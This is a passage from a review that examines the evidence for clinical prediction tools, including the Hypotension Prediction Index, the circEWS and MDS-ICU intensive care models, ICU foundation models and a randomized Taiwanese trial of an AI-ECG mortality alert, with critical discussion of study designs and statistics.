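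They also deny that the index only tracks mean pressure. Mean pressure is not one of the 23 features, all of which combine several measurements, and at a pressure of 75 the index can range from 7 to 98. This rules out the simplest version of the criticism, that the model predicts a fall with certainty whenever pressure is below 75. But combined features can still carry information about pressure, and pressure accounted for 77% of the variation in the index. The remaining 23% may reflect differences in the shape of the wave, but it did not raise the AUROC above that of pressure alone.

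Another argument is that any slowly changing measurement predicts its own future. Pressure has to pass through 70 on its way to 65, so we should expect current pressure to have a high AUROC. Davies and colleagues showed that heart rate predicts future heart rate just as well. This explains why current pressure is hard to outperform, but an anaesthetist deciding whether to buy the index still needs to know whether it predicts better than current pressure does.

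Their most practical objection is that treating everyone whose pressure reaches 72 would be unnecessary for many patients. Only 18% of readings at exactly 72 were followed by low pressure within 15 minutes. Two Dutch studies measured how often the index's own alarm is wrong, which is the important comparison.

### A plain alarm at 72

Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024), in *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, followed 100 surgical patients. For predicting low pressure within five minutes, the AUROC was 0.89 for the index, 0.88 for current pressure and 0.66 for the change in pressure, which was the comparison used in the 2018 study. The index's standard alarm was correct 31.9% of the time, compared with 32.9% for an alarm at 72 mm Hg, so if a pressure alarm would cause too much treatment, the index's alarm would too.

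Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, found one respect in which the index did better. When it stays at 85 or above for 40 seconds, the monitor also opens a pop-up window suggesting treatment. In 91 patients with 448 episodes of low pressure, these pop-ups were right far more often than an ordinary pressure alarm. The researchers then applied the same 40-second rule to pressure:

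| Alert | Share of alerts that were right | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or above | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 or above for 40 seconds | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 72 | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 72 for 40 seconds | 50.2% | 0.5% |

Most of the pop-up's advantage came from the delay, which filters out brief dips in blood pressure. Drew and colleagues had similarly found that a short delay would remove many unneeded heart-rhythm alarms. Current monitors do not offer the 40-second pressure alarm, so the pop-up gives anaesthetists fewer false alerts than the alternative available to them.

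The pop-ups came an average of 2.6 minutes before the pressure fell, and the 40-second pressure alarm gave essentially the same amount of warning. Rellum and colleagues counted an alert as correct only if it stayed on until the episode began, which probably shortened these times. Two or three minutes is enough to give a drug, but it is much less warning than the 15 minutes in the original study would suggest.

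Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024) argue in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension* that the selection bias may have caused the index to learn almost entirely from mean pressure. The comparisons since 2022 fit that explanation, but they would also fit a well-trained model if the shape of the wave adds little information beyond mean pressure. Retraining the model on unselected readings could distinguish the two explanations.

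### Less time at low pressure

Even if the index adds no information to a pressure reading, it could help by prompting anaesthetists to act sooner. Trials usually measure hypotension with a time-weighted average, which combines how far the pressure falls below 65 mm Hg with how long it stays there. For example, ten minutes at 60 mm Hg in a 200-minute operation gives (5 × 10) ÷ 200, or 0.25 mm Hg.

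Wijnberge and colleagues published the best-known early trial in 2020, which 60 patients completed at a hospital in Amsterdam. The median time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.10 mm Hg with the index and 0.44 mm Hg with standard care, and the median time at low pressure was 8 minutes with the index and 33 minutes with standard care. Later that year, Maheshwari and colleagues reported a trial of 214 patients in which the median time-weighted average was 0.14 mm Hg in both groups. Clinicians in that trial could ignore the suggested treatment, and Rellum and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that the index works only if clinicians act on enough of the alarms.

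Most of the smaller trials have found a reduction in hypotension. *Year in Review 2025* describes a lung surgery trial of 150 patients by Habicher and colleagues, in which the index group had fewer and shorter episodes. *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* reports a trial of 96 women having planned caesareans, in which hypotension averaged 0.24 mm Hg in the index group and 1.67 mm Hg in the control group. But the control group had ordinary cuff monitoring, and if the cuff took a reading only every few minutes, continuous measurement alone could explain much of that difference.

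The trials by Wijnberge and by Habicher have a similar problem, because only the index group had a treatment protocol. In Habicher's trial, an index of 70 or more led to a series of checks. Patients whose hearts would respond to more fluid got fluid, those with a weak heart output got a drug to strengthen it, and those whose blood pressure was still low got a drug to constrict their blood vessels. The control group got the usual care. These trials show that the index and a protocol together reduce low blood pressure, but a protocol alone might do so too.

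*Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* (2025) describes a trial better designed to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the protocol. It divided 75 patients having major face, mouth or throat surgery into three groups of 25: standard care, a protocol without the index, and a protocol with it. Patients in the index group spent a median of 7 minutes with low blood pressure, compared with 46 minutes under standard care. The trial was too small to establish how much the prediction adds to the protocol.

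The most direct test would use the same protocol in both groups, triggered by the index in one and by a pressure below 72 mmHg in the other. None of these trials used this design.

More treatment can also push blood pressure too high. Enevoldsen and Vistisen mention a trial in which patients in the index group spent less time with low pressure but more time with high pressure.

### Fewer complications?

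The largest trial, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), measured kidney injury directly. It analysed 917 patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. In the index group, a value above 80 triggered a protocol for giving fluid or drugs, while anaesthetists treated the control group as they normally would. Edwards had no role in the trial, though several of the researchers had received fees from the company.

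| Outcome | Index and protocol (459 patients) | Usual care (458 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Deaths within 30 days | 5 | 4 |
| Median hospital stay | 6 days | 6 days |
| Received drugs to raise blood pressure or support the heart | 89.1% | 76.9% |

None of the differences in patients' outcomes was statistically significant. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%, which was optimistic, and the rate with usual care was only 7%. The results are compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in risk to a 49% increase. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a modest one.

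It is also hard to tell which part of the plan failed, because the researchers did not record how long patients spent at low blood pressure or how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol. The index may have made little difference to blood pressure. The hospitals had experience with advanced monitoring, and 46% of the control group had their cardiac output monitored during surgery, so those patients' pressure may already have been well controlled without the index.

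Alternatively, the index may have reduced low pressure without protecting the kidneys. In *Beyond the numbers*, a commentary on the trial, Passos, Melo and colleagues (2026) point out that low pressure may be a sign of frailty or difficult surgery as well as a cause of harm. Raising the pressure would then leave the underlying risk unchanged. Blood flow through the kidneys also depends on pressure in the veins, which can rise during abdominal surgery. Drugs that constrict blood vessels can raise measured blood pressure without restoring normal flow through the kidneys. The index group got more of these drugs, which could have partly offset any benefit from higher pressure.

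Habicher's trial measured both hypotension and kidney injury. Hypotension fell in the index group, but 5 of its 75 patients had kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 who received standard care. Eight cases are far too few to show whether the index helped or harmed patients.

Better evidence on the second step comes from trials that did not use the index. *A sub-study of the POISE-3 randomized trial* (2025) found that keeping mean pressure above 80 during surgery and stopping blood pressure medicines around the time of the operation did not lower the risk of kidney injury, compared with a strategy aimed at avoiding high pressure. But Passos and colleagues cite a French trial, INPRESS, in which patients had less organ damage when doctors matched the pressure target to each patient's normal level. The index forecasts a fall below 65 for every patient, although a pressure of 70 may be harmless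 for one person and too low for someone with long-standing high blood pressure.

In the caesarean trial, women in the index group did have less nausea and vomiting, a benefit that patients would notice. Low blood pressure under spinal anaesthesia can cause nausea within minutes, so preventing it could help patients even if it doesn't protect their kidneys.

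## Models trained on whole intensive care records: circEWS and MDS-ICU

HeRO uses the heartbeat, and the Hypotension Prediction Index uses a single pressure waveform. A hospital's intensive care record also holds laboratory results, ventilator settings, drug doses, operations and nurses' ratings of consciousness. A model trained on the whole record can combine information that no single signal contains. For example, a mean blood pressure of 70 mm Hg may be harmless in a patient who maintains it unaided, but worrying in one who needs a high dose of noradrenaline to reach it.

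Many of these extra inputs, such as drug doses and the choice of laboratory tests, reflect staff decisions. These inputs help a model predict what will happen in the hospital that produced the records, but another hospital may order tests and give drugs differently.

### circEWS: circulatory failure in the next eight hours

circEWS is an early system of this kind, which Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, developed from the records of a large intensive care unit in Bern. The archive covered 54,225 admissions, of which the team used 36,098, from January 2008 to June 2016. It stored monitor readings every two minutes and held more than 3 billion data points, about ten times as many as MIMIC-III, a public collection from Boston.

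A patient counted as having circulatory failure if blood lactate was at least 2 mmol/L while either mean arterial pressure was 65 mm Hg or lower or the patient was receiving a drug to raise blood pressure or strengthen the heartbeat. Lactate builds up when tissues get too little oxygen, so a high value suggests that poor circulation is already doing harm.

By this definition, 11,046 patients had 45,886 episodes, or about four each, so about three quarters were repeats. A warning of a fourth episode is less useful than a warning of the first, because staff are already watching and treating the patient.

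The researchers put all the measurements on a five-minute grid, filled in missing values, and calculated 5,278 features. Besides the current values and fixed facts such as age, these described:

- each measurement's recent course, summarised over several lengths of time
- how often staff had taken the measurement
- the patient's earlier periods of instability
- how closely recent readings matched short patterns that tend to precede trouble, known as shapelets.

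They then compared several kinds of machine learning model, including deep neural networks. Gradient-boosted decision trees did best. This method builds many small decision trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the trees before it, and adds up their outputs.

The table compares the full model with a smaller one and with a decision tree that used only the latest values of the three measurements in the definition of circulatory failure. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing would score about 0.03, because circulatory failure followed within eight hours of 3.1% of the time points.

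| Model | Inputs | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 500 features from 112 variables | 0.940 | 0.467 |
| Compact | 176 features from 17 variables | 0.939 | 0.454 |
| Simple tree | Latest pressure, lactate and drug dose | 0.883 | 0.254 |

Unlike the Hypotension Prediction Index, circEWS predicted clearly better than the readings that define its target. But most of the record added little, since 17 variables did almost as well as 112. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, a later study from China, tested models that used only heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, recorded every second in 1,702 patients. They performed about as well as models that also had laboratory results and patient characteristics.

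Lactate was the most important variable in circEWS, followed by mean arterial pressure. The useful features for lactate included both its value and how it was being measured, so the model may have been picking up doctors' suspicions, as eCARTv5 may do.

### Turning the score into alerts

circEWS recalculates its score every five minutes. If it sounded an alert every time the score was above the threshold, a patient at steady high risk would set off 12 an hour. Hyland and colleagues therefore silenced it for 30 minutes after each alert. If the patient went into circulatory failure and recovered during that half hour, the silence ended early so that the system could warn of a relapse.

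An episode counted as caught if an alert came between eight hours and five minutes before it. circEWS caught 90.0% of episodes, and 81.8% more than two hours ahead. In the *Nature Medicine* version, Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2020) report an average of 0.05 alerts per patient per hour, or one per patient every 20 hours. A full 20-bed unit would get about one an hour. That is far fewer than the 187 audible alarms per bed per day in San Francisco, but the alerts would still add to alarm fatigue if the unit left its other alarms on.

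The team validated the compact model externally on MIMIC-III, a set of records from a Boston hospital. Only 1.8% of time points there came within eight hours of circulatory failure, so the team adjusted the results to Bern's rate of 3.1%. This is reasonable for comparing the two hospitals, but it makes the alerts look more reliable than Boston's staff would have found them. If half of a system's warnings are right at a rate of 3.1%, only about 36% will be right at 1.8%. The Bern and Boston tests both used stored records, so no doctor acted on a warning.

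The Bern team's dataset, HiRID, is now freely accessible and covers almost 34,000 admissions, according to *Forecasting medical state transition using machine learning methods*. *Early prediction of respiratory failure in the intensive care unit* (2021) applied the same approach to the lungs, using an enlarged set of 62,551 admissions. Researchers still use the circulatory task as a benchmark. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) used a version with a 12-hour prediction horizon.

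### MDS-ICU: one ECG and 801 other features

HiRID contains no raw heart tracings. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026) describes MDS-ICU (Multimodal Decision Support in the ICU), which does use them. The researchers used MIMIC-IV, a newer collection from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III, and built one sample around each ten-second, 12-lead ECG recorded in intensive care, for a total of 63,001 samples from 27,062 patients. Each sample combines the ECG with all the data they extracted from the patient's record for the period from admission to intensive care up to that ECG.

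Two neural networks, called encoders, turn these inputs into lists of numbers. The ECG encoder, S4, belongs to a family called structured state-space models. It moves along the tracing one step at a time and keeps a running summary, the state. In simplified form, each layer computes:

new state = A × previous state + B × current input

output = C × new state

The training sets are A, B and C. The encoder stacks four blocks and then condenses their output. Each block carries its state over from step to step, so a beat near the start of the tracing can still affect the output at the end.

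The other encoder, RealMLP, processes the 801 tabular features. For each vital sign and laboratory test, these include the lowest, highest, first and last values and the time since the last measurement. The researchers calculated the same summaries for the changes between successive readings. For example, if a patient's creatinine goes from 1.0 to 1.4 to 2.1, the changes are 0.4 and 0.7, which shows that the rise is speeding up. They replaced missing values with the median from the training patients and added a marker to show that the value was not measured. RealMLP rescales all these features and passes them through layers that form weighted sums.

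The system joins the two lists end to end and uses the result to estimate 33 probabilities at once. Nine are for death within various periods, 13 for receiving a class of drug in the next 24 hours, five for acute events, and six for the failure of particular organs.

### What the ECG adds

To measure the ECG's contribution, López Alcaraz and colleagues also trained the tabular encoder alone. They kept about 5% of the data for testing and never split a patient's samples between training and test sets.

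| Outcome | Positive samples in all the data | AUROC without ECG | AUROC with ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 33 outcomes | – | 0.858 | 0.865 |
| Death in intensive care | 7,028 | 0.846 | 0.881 |
| Antiarrhythmic drug | 6,663 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| Severe shortage of oxygen | 4,343 | 0.665 | 0.759 |
| Invasive ventilation | 27,257 | 0.970 | 0.972 |
| Kidney dysfunction | 20,978 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
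| Cardiac arrest | 204 | 0.810 | 0.918 |

The average gain is small, but by the researchers' count the ECG significantly improved 14 of the 33 predictions, including most of those for death. It made little difference to calibration. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, fell from 0.084 to 0.078 for death in hospital and barely changed for ventilation, blood pressure drugs or kidney dysfunction.

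The gain for cardiac arrest is the most striking but has the weakest evidence. The test set probably had only about ten positive samples (one twentieth of 204). Each would then account for about a tenth of the AUROC, so moving two of them from the middle of the risk ranking to the top would raise it by about 0.10, nearly the whole gain. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC with the ECG is 0.83 to 1.00.

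The cardiac arrest label is also doubtful. López Alcaraz and colleagues counted an arrest whenever the record showed cardioversion or defibrillation, which are electric shocks to the heart. But doctors often use cardioversion to correct an irregular rhythm, such as atrial fibrillation, in patients whose hearts are still beating, and many true arrests involve rhythms that a shock cannot treat. An ECG that shows atrial fibrillation could therefore help the model predict a planned cardioversion without helping it predict cardiac arrest.

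Some of the printed results must also be wrong. The 33 AUROCs without the ECG average 0.850, not 0.858 as printed. For 23 outcomes, including cardiac arrest, the appendix lists the same figure to four decimal places for the tabular network and a boosted-tree model, which is very unlikely for two different methods. The 0.810 for cardiac arrest may be the boosted-tree model's result. If so, the network without the ECG could have done better than the table shows, which would make the ECG's contribution smaller.

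### Four clinicians, two language models and 20 samples

López Alcaraz and colleagues then asked four clinicians with intensive care experience to predict, yes or no, four outcomes for each of 20 test samples: death in hospital, blood pressure drugs, invasive ventilation and kidney dysfunction. The clinicians had the same tabular data as the model and a plot of the ECG. The researchers also tested two then-current language models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same task with the tabular data alone.

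In 16 comparisons with the model (four clinicians on four outcomes), the clinicians did better in two, about equally well in five and worse in nine. The language models did better than the model in one of their eight comparisons and worse in five.

The clinicians then saw the model's probabilities and could change their answers. After that, they did better than the model in six comparisons and worse in five. The Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, rose by an average of 0.12 for the clinicians and 0.16 for the language models. Guessing scores 0 on this index and perfect answers score 1. Individual changes varied widely. Claude's index for ventilation rose from 0.30 to 0.80, while one clinician's fell from 0.22 to 0.

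With 20 samples, changing one answer can move the index by about 0.1, so the average improvement is roughly one more correct answer per clinician for each outcome. No comparison group reviewed the cases a second time without the model's help, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same cases again.

The comparison also put the clinicians at a disadvantage. The researchers had left current drugs out of the model's inputs to keep the data manageable, so the clinicians had to predict whether a patient would get blood pressure drugs without knowing whether the patient was already on them. At the bedside they would know this and could also examine the patient. The result shows that the model predicted better than four clinicians who were limited to the same data, which is a much narrower claim than outperforming clinical judgement.

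### Treatments as targets

Eighteen of the 33 outcomes are treatments. Sixteen of these are the 13 drug classes, both kinds of ventilation, and ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The other two have labels that don't name a treatment. The outcome labelled "cardiac arrest" is an electric shock, and the one labelled "cardiovascular dysfunction" is the use of drugs to support blood pressure.

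A treatment depends on the doctor as well as the patient. If doctors in one hospital start noradrenaline when mean pressure falls to 65 and those in another wait until 60, two identical patients can have different outcomes in the data. López Alcaraz and colleagues acknowledge that the drug and ventilation targets are therapy decisions, which clinical preferences may affect. Forecasts of these treatments could help a unit plan its staffing or supplies, but they are less useful to a doctor deciding on treatment, because a high probability of sedation means only that doctors in the training data usually sedated similar patients. circEWS has a milder form of the same problem, since starting a drug can mark the beginning of an episode.

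Much of the AUROC of 0.972 for predicting invasive ventilation in the next 24 hours may come from recognising patients who will stay on a ventilator they are already using. In 54% of the samples, the patient had already been on invasive ventilation, and López Alcaraz and colleagues do not describe removing these patients before testing the prediction. A test restricted to patients who were breathing on their own would be more useful to doctors.

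The MDS-ICU data include a patient only at times when someone recorded a 12-lead ECG, which happened about 1.9 times per stay. Staff may order an ECG as routine or because they suspect a heart problem, so the samples over-represent moments when somebody was already concerned. MDS-ICU's accuracy between ECGs is unknown, whereas circEWS made a prediction every five minutes. A unit could run MDS-ICU more often by using the monitor's continuous tracing, but that usually has fewer leads, and the researchers did not test it.

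They could not test the system at a second hospital either, because they found no public dataset with comparable waveforms and records. Research on public data shares this weakness more widely. The Boston hospital behind MIMIC supplied the training data for MDS-ICU and the external test data for both circEWS and the Chinese vital-sign models. Good results there are evidence that a model works at one more hospital, but several such results are not independent evidence that models work everywhere.

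### Pretrained models and new hospitals

Since 2024, researchers have tried to make models less dependent on one hospital by pretraining them. A pretrained model, often called a foundation model, first learns general patterns from a large set of records without needing labelled outcomes. Researchers then adapt it to a particular prediction with far less data. *PULSE-ICU* (Jang, Yoon and Lee, 2025) adapted one pretrained intensive care model to 18 tasks, including predicting death and the need for treatment. Pretraining also works for ECGs, and López Alcaraz and colleagues suggest using a pretrained ECG encoder in future systems.

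Individual intensive care datasets are small for training models on whole patient records, so *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (Burger, Sergeev and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining them. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether such models work in health systems other than the ones they were trained in. It used 122,251 hospital stays from three health systems in Chicago and Boston, after experts had converted the records to a common format.

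Their model treats a stay as a sequence of events, such as "albumin test ordered" or "arterial oxygen in the lowest tenth", and during pretraining it learns to predict the next event. The researchers then feed it a patient's first 24 hours and fit a logistic regression on the numbers it produces to predict each of 12 later outcomes. For every outcome except death, they excluded patients who had it in the first 24 hours, which avoids the ventilation problem in MDS-ICU.

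| Model | Average AUROC in the health system that supplied the training data | Average AUROC in the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 |
| Boosted trees | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Pretrained event model | 0.810 | 0.785 |

The boosted trees, built with the same software as circEWS, lost about 0.08 when tested at a different hospital, while the pretrained model lost 0.025. Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers ran the test, since they describe fitting the final regressions on "each respective training set". If that means the new hospital's records, the pretrained model was partly fitted to local data and the trees were not.

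Pretraining on all three systems together added little for a hospital with plenty of data, raising the average AUROC from 0.810 to 0.816. Burkhart and colleagues also tried federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only the resulting weights. The best version came within 0.02 of a comparable model trained on the pooled records, so privacy rules need not prevent hospitals from collaborating. Federated learning helped hospitals with little data the most, and local models generally caught up once they were trained on several thousand patients.

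Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, found that pretraining helped most when there were fewer than 5,000 local patients. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, which compared data from Dresden and Boston, found that local models generally performed better when enough local data were available. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) measures how many local patients a hospital would need to match a model from elsewhere. A hospital with very few patients should use the outside model as it is, one with more should adapt that model to its own data, and one with enough can ignore the outside data.

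Models that predict treatment decisions transfer especially poorly between hospitals. In *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025), a pretrained model predicted intensive care admission and the start of ventilation poorly at a second hospital unless the researchers retrained it on local data. They attribute this partly to hospital policies, bed availability and triage during the COVID-19 pandemic, which a patient's record may not show.

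*A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (Burger, Chopard and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest model, ICareFM, which was trained on about 650,000 stays in the United States, Europe and China. Its developers include Martin Faltys and Gunnar Rätsch, who also helped develop circEWS. During pretraining, ICareFM learns to predict the time until various events. The researchers report that it outperformed conventional models in hospitals whose data it had not been trained on, and that it could make some predictions it had not been specifically trained to make.

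ICareFM has since been tested at Robert Bosch Krankenhaus, a hospital in Stuttgart. It did better there than local models trained on more than 60,000 stays, according to a talk summary published by CAIM (2026), the Medical University of Vienna's centre for AI in medicine. In the other studies, local models caught up after training on only a few thousand patients. However, the researchers had adapted this version of ICareFM in stages, so the result does not show that a hospital could use the original model unchanged. Moritz Fuchs, who gave the talk in August 2026, is one of ICareFM's developers.

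These comparisons all measure predictions on existing data. *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness* (2026), a critique in *Critical Care Medicine*, points out that researchers have published hundreds of models to support decisions in intensive care, but hospitals have used only a handful at the bedside and rigorous trials have tested even fewer.

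## An ECG mortality alert tested in Taiwan

An alert developed at Taiwan's National Defense Medical Center has been tested in a randomized trial with death as the primary outcome. Few of the models that use intensive care records have reached such a trial. The alert is for patients in emergency departments and hospital wards. A neural network uses one ordinary 12-lead ECG, far less data than circEWS or MDS-ICU needs, to estimate the patient's risk of dying within 90 days. If the risk is high, the system sends the doctor a text message.

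*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports that 3.6% of patients died within 90 days when their doctors could receive the alerts, compared with 4.3% when their doctors could not. Topol, in *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving*, calls the trial a major milestone. He had reviewed 88 earlier randomized trials of medical AI, and none was designed mainly to reduce deaths.

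### From a ten-second ECG to a text message

*Prognostic Significance of AI-Enhanced ECG for Emergency Department Patients* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the same network or a closely related one. Its only input is the raw ECG tracing. The network is convolutional, meaning it slides small filters along the tracing. Each filter responds to a particular shape, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns.

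The developers trained this 82-layer network on more than 450,000 ECGs, along with records of which patients had died and when. They did not specify which features it should use, so any pattern that tended to precede death could raise the score. The network predicts death from any cause, including cancer and lung disease, whereas a model built from Swedish ECGs predicts only sudden cardiac death.

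The program then ranks each score against a hospital-wide reference group and labels the top 5% as high risk, the same threshold given in *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*, a summary of the trial. The risk of death among patients with this label varies between groups. In the trial, 23% of patients with high-risk ECGs died within 90 days under usual care. Su and colleagues studied 11,508 emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 3.9% of the high-risk patients died, presumably because doctors had kept the sickest people in hospital. The AUROC was also lower for these visits, at 0.786 for the first ECG, compared with 0.886 in the model's earlier validation. It was 0.833 for a second ECG taken shortly before the patient left.

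During the trial, an alert reached the doctor's phone within minutes. According to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, the message identified the patient and then read, "An ECG indicates high risk of mortality. Please intensively attend to patient's conditions." It included links to the ECG and the prediction, but no diagnosis or suggested treatment. Doctors received no message for lower scores but could look them up in the patient's record.

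### Fewer deaths among patients with high-risk ECGs

The trial covered 15,965 adults, with an average age of 61, under the care of 39 emergency and internal medicine doctors at two hospitals. The researchers randomized individual patients, so the same doctors treated people in both groups. The network also scored the control group's ECGs, but doctors could not see those results until the trial ended.

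*Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, a conference abstract by Lin, Lin and Liu, gives the size of each group. The figures for patients without a high-risk ECG are calculated from the other figures.

| Outcome within 90 days | With alerts | Without alerts | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, all patients | 3.6% of 8,001 | 4.3% of 7,964 | 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
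| Death, high-risk ECG | 16.0% of 709 | 23.0% of 688 | 0.69 (0.53–0.90) |
| Death, no high-risk ECG | about 2.4% of 7,292 | about 2.5% of 7,276 | – |
| Cardiac death, high-risk ECG | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01–0.56) |

The difference of 0.7 percentage points means one death averted for every 143 patients whose ECGs the system analyzed (1 ÷ 0.007). Across the confidence interval for the hazard ratio, this number ranges from about 80 to about 2,400.

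Most of those 143 patients would never trigger a message. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, the difference in mortality was 7 percentage points, or one death averted for every 14 patients flagged. Each doctor had an average of only 18 flagged patients over the trial, so alert fatigue was probably not a serious problem.

The alert group had about 54 fewer deaths than the control group. About 45 of these were among patients with high-risk ECGs, which triggered a message to doctors in the alert group. The difference in effect between high-risk and other patients was statistically significant (P = 0.026). This pattern makes it more believable that the alerts reduced deaths. If the alert group had simply been healthier to begin with, it would probably have had noticeably fewer deaths among the other patients too. There was also no sign in those patients' results that low scores led doctors to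 neglect anyone.

The alert would still miss many deaths. In the control group, patients with high-risk ECGs accounted for about 158 of roughly 342 deaths, or 46%. The rest died without an ECG that would have triggered a message.

In *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (Merschel, 2023), Chin Lin, who led the research, said that AI is "much better than doctors" at identifying early signs of potential death. The trial could not establish this because it compared care with and without the alert, not the network's predictions with doctors' predictions.

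### How firm the result is

The upper confidence limit of 0.99 is just below 1, the value that would mean no effect. About three more deaths in the alert group, beyond the roughly 288 that occurred, would have raised the limit to 1. HeRO's mortality result was similarly fragile, but mortality was only a secondary outcome in that trial, whereas the Taiwanese researchers had made it their main outcome. *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives* concludes that the system "unambiguously saved lives", which is too strong for a single result with a confidence interval this close to 1.

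The reported 93% reduction in cardiac deaths is based on very few deaths. The percentages correspond to one or two cardiac deaths among flagged patients in the alert group and about 16 in the control group. Reclassifying the cause of a few deaths would change the hazard ratio greatly, and a cause of death is much easier to misjudge than whether a patient died. A true reduction that large is also implausible for a message that recommends no particular treatment.

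Flagged patients in the alert group had about 45 fewer deaths than those in the control group, but only about 15 fewer cardiac deaths. Either the alert also prevents deaths from other causes, or some of the apparent benefit is due to chance.

The trial is registered as single-blind. Doctors necessarily knew when they had received an alert, and they were treating control patients at the same time. This could have biased the result in either direction. As in the HeRO and CoMET trials, staff may have become more watchful with control patients too, which would hide some of the benefit. But giving a flagged patient an intensive care bed or an hour of a doctor's time may leave less for others. If control patients received less care as a result, the trial would overestimate the benefit of using the alert for every patient. Randomizing whole hospitals would largely avoid both problems.

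In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) nevertheless rated the trial at low risk of bias in every applicable category. Doctors' knowledge of the groups could not have affected whether a death was counted.

### What doctors did after an alert

Flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care than those in the control group. They also had more treatment for abnormal heart rhythms, more echocardiograms and more blood tests for electrolytes, the salts that help control the heartbeat. This extra care suggests plausible ways the alert could have prevented deaths. For example, a dangerously high potassium level can change the ECG and stop the heart, and doctors can treat it quickly once they detect it. But the researchers could not determine which part of the extra care prevented deaths, and Topol considers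 this the trial's main limitation.

According to Chin Lin, the alert helped most when a patient did not look very ill. Doctors would have given obviously critical patients intensive care anyway, but an alert about someone with milder symptoms made them look again. The researchers had asked doctors to take the alerts seriously but let them decide what care to give.

Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved, gave Merschel a different explanation. He said the predictions themselves may have mattered less than the extra time and testing that flagged patients received, since closely watched patients tend to do better. Both explanations depend on extra attention, but they differ on whether the neural network is needed to direct it. A message about patients with a high National Early Warning Score, or about the oldest and frailest patients, might have worked as well. The trial did not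 test this, because it compared the alert only with usual care.

The result also complicates one explanation for why HeRO seemed to help while CoMET did not, which is that a HeRO warning pointed to a specific response. The Taiwanese message was at least as vague as a rising CoMET score, but it went straight to a doctor who could order tests or arrange intensive care, with an instruction to act. The trial also counted only deaths, so an early move to intensive care did not count as a failure.

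### The cost of preventing a death

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports a later cost analysis of the trial that estimated an extra cost of $59,500 per death averted. At one death averted per 143 patients, this is about $420 for each patient whose ECG the system read.

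The 95% confidence interval runs from −$4,657 to $385,950. The calculation divides the extra cost by the number of deaths averted, so the cost per death averted is very high if the alert prevents very few deaths. A negative value would mean that the alert saves money as well as lives.

Even $59,500 is hard to judge without knowing how long the survivors live. The cost would be about $30,000 per healthy year if each gained two years in good health, but far higher if many died soon after the 90 days. The same review cites an American analysis of a different ECG alert, for weak pumping of the heart, that calculated a cost of $27,858 per healthy year.

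### Alerts for specific heart conditions

The same research group has tested alerts that give doctors a suspected diagnosis from the network. One detects heart attacks in which a blocked artery needs urgent reopening and notifies the cardiologist on duty. In a randomized trial called ARISE, the median time from a patient's arrival to the reopening of the artery fell from 96 minutes to 82. Only 132 emergency patients had such a heart attack, but the reduction was statistically significant (P = 0.002). Of the alerts, 89.5% were correct, compared with 12.9% for an existing Philips program. Lin and colleagues suggest that this accuracy is partly why cardiologists responded, even late at night.

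Another alert detects atrial fibrillation, which can cause strokes. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECGs for Atrial Fibrillation Identification and Enhanced Oral Anticoagulant Adoption* (2025) describes a trial that randomized 233 non-cardiologists to work with or without alerts. The network found previously unrecorded atrial fibrillation in 520 of their patients who were at risk of stroke. With alerts, 23.3% of these patients received a prescription for a newer blood-thinning drug, compared with 12.0% without. Rates of stroke and death did not differ significantly between the groups, but 520 patients are too few to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

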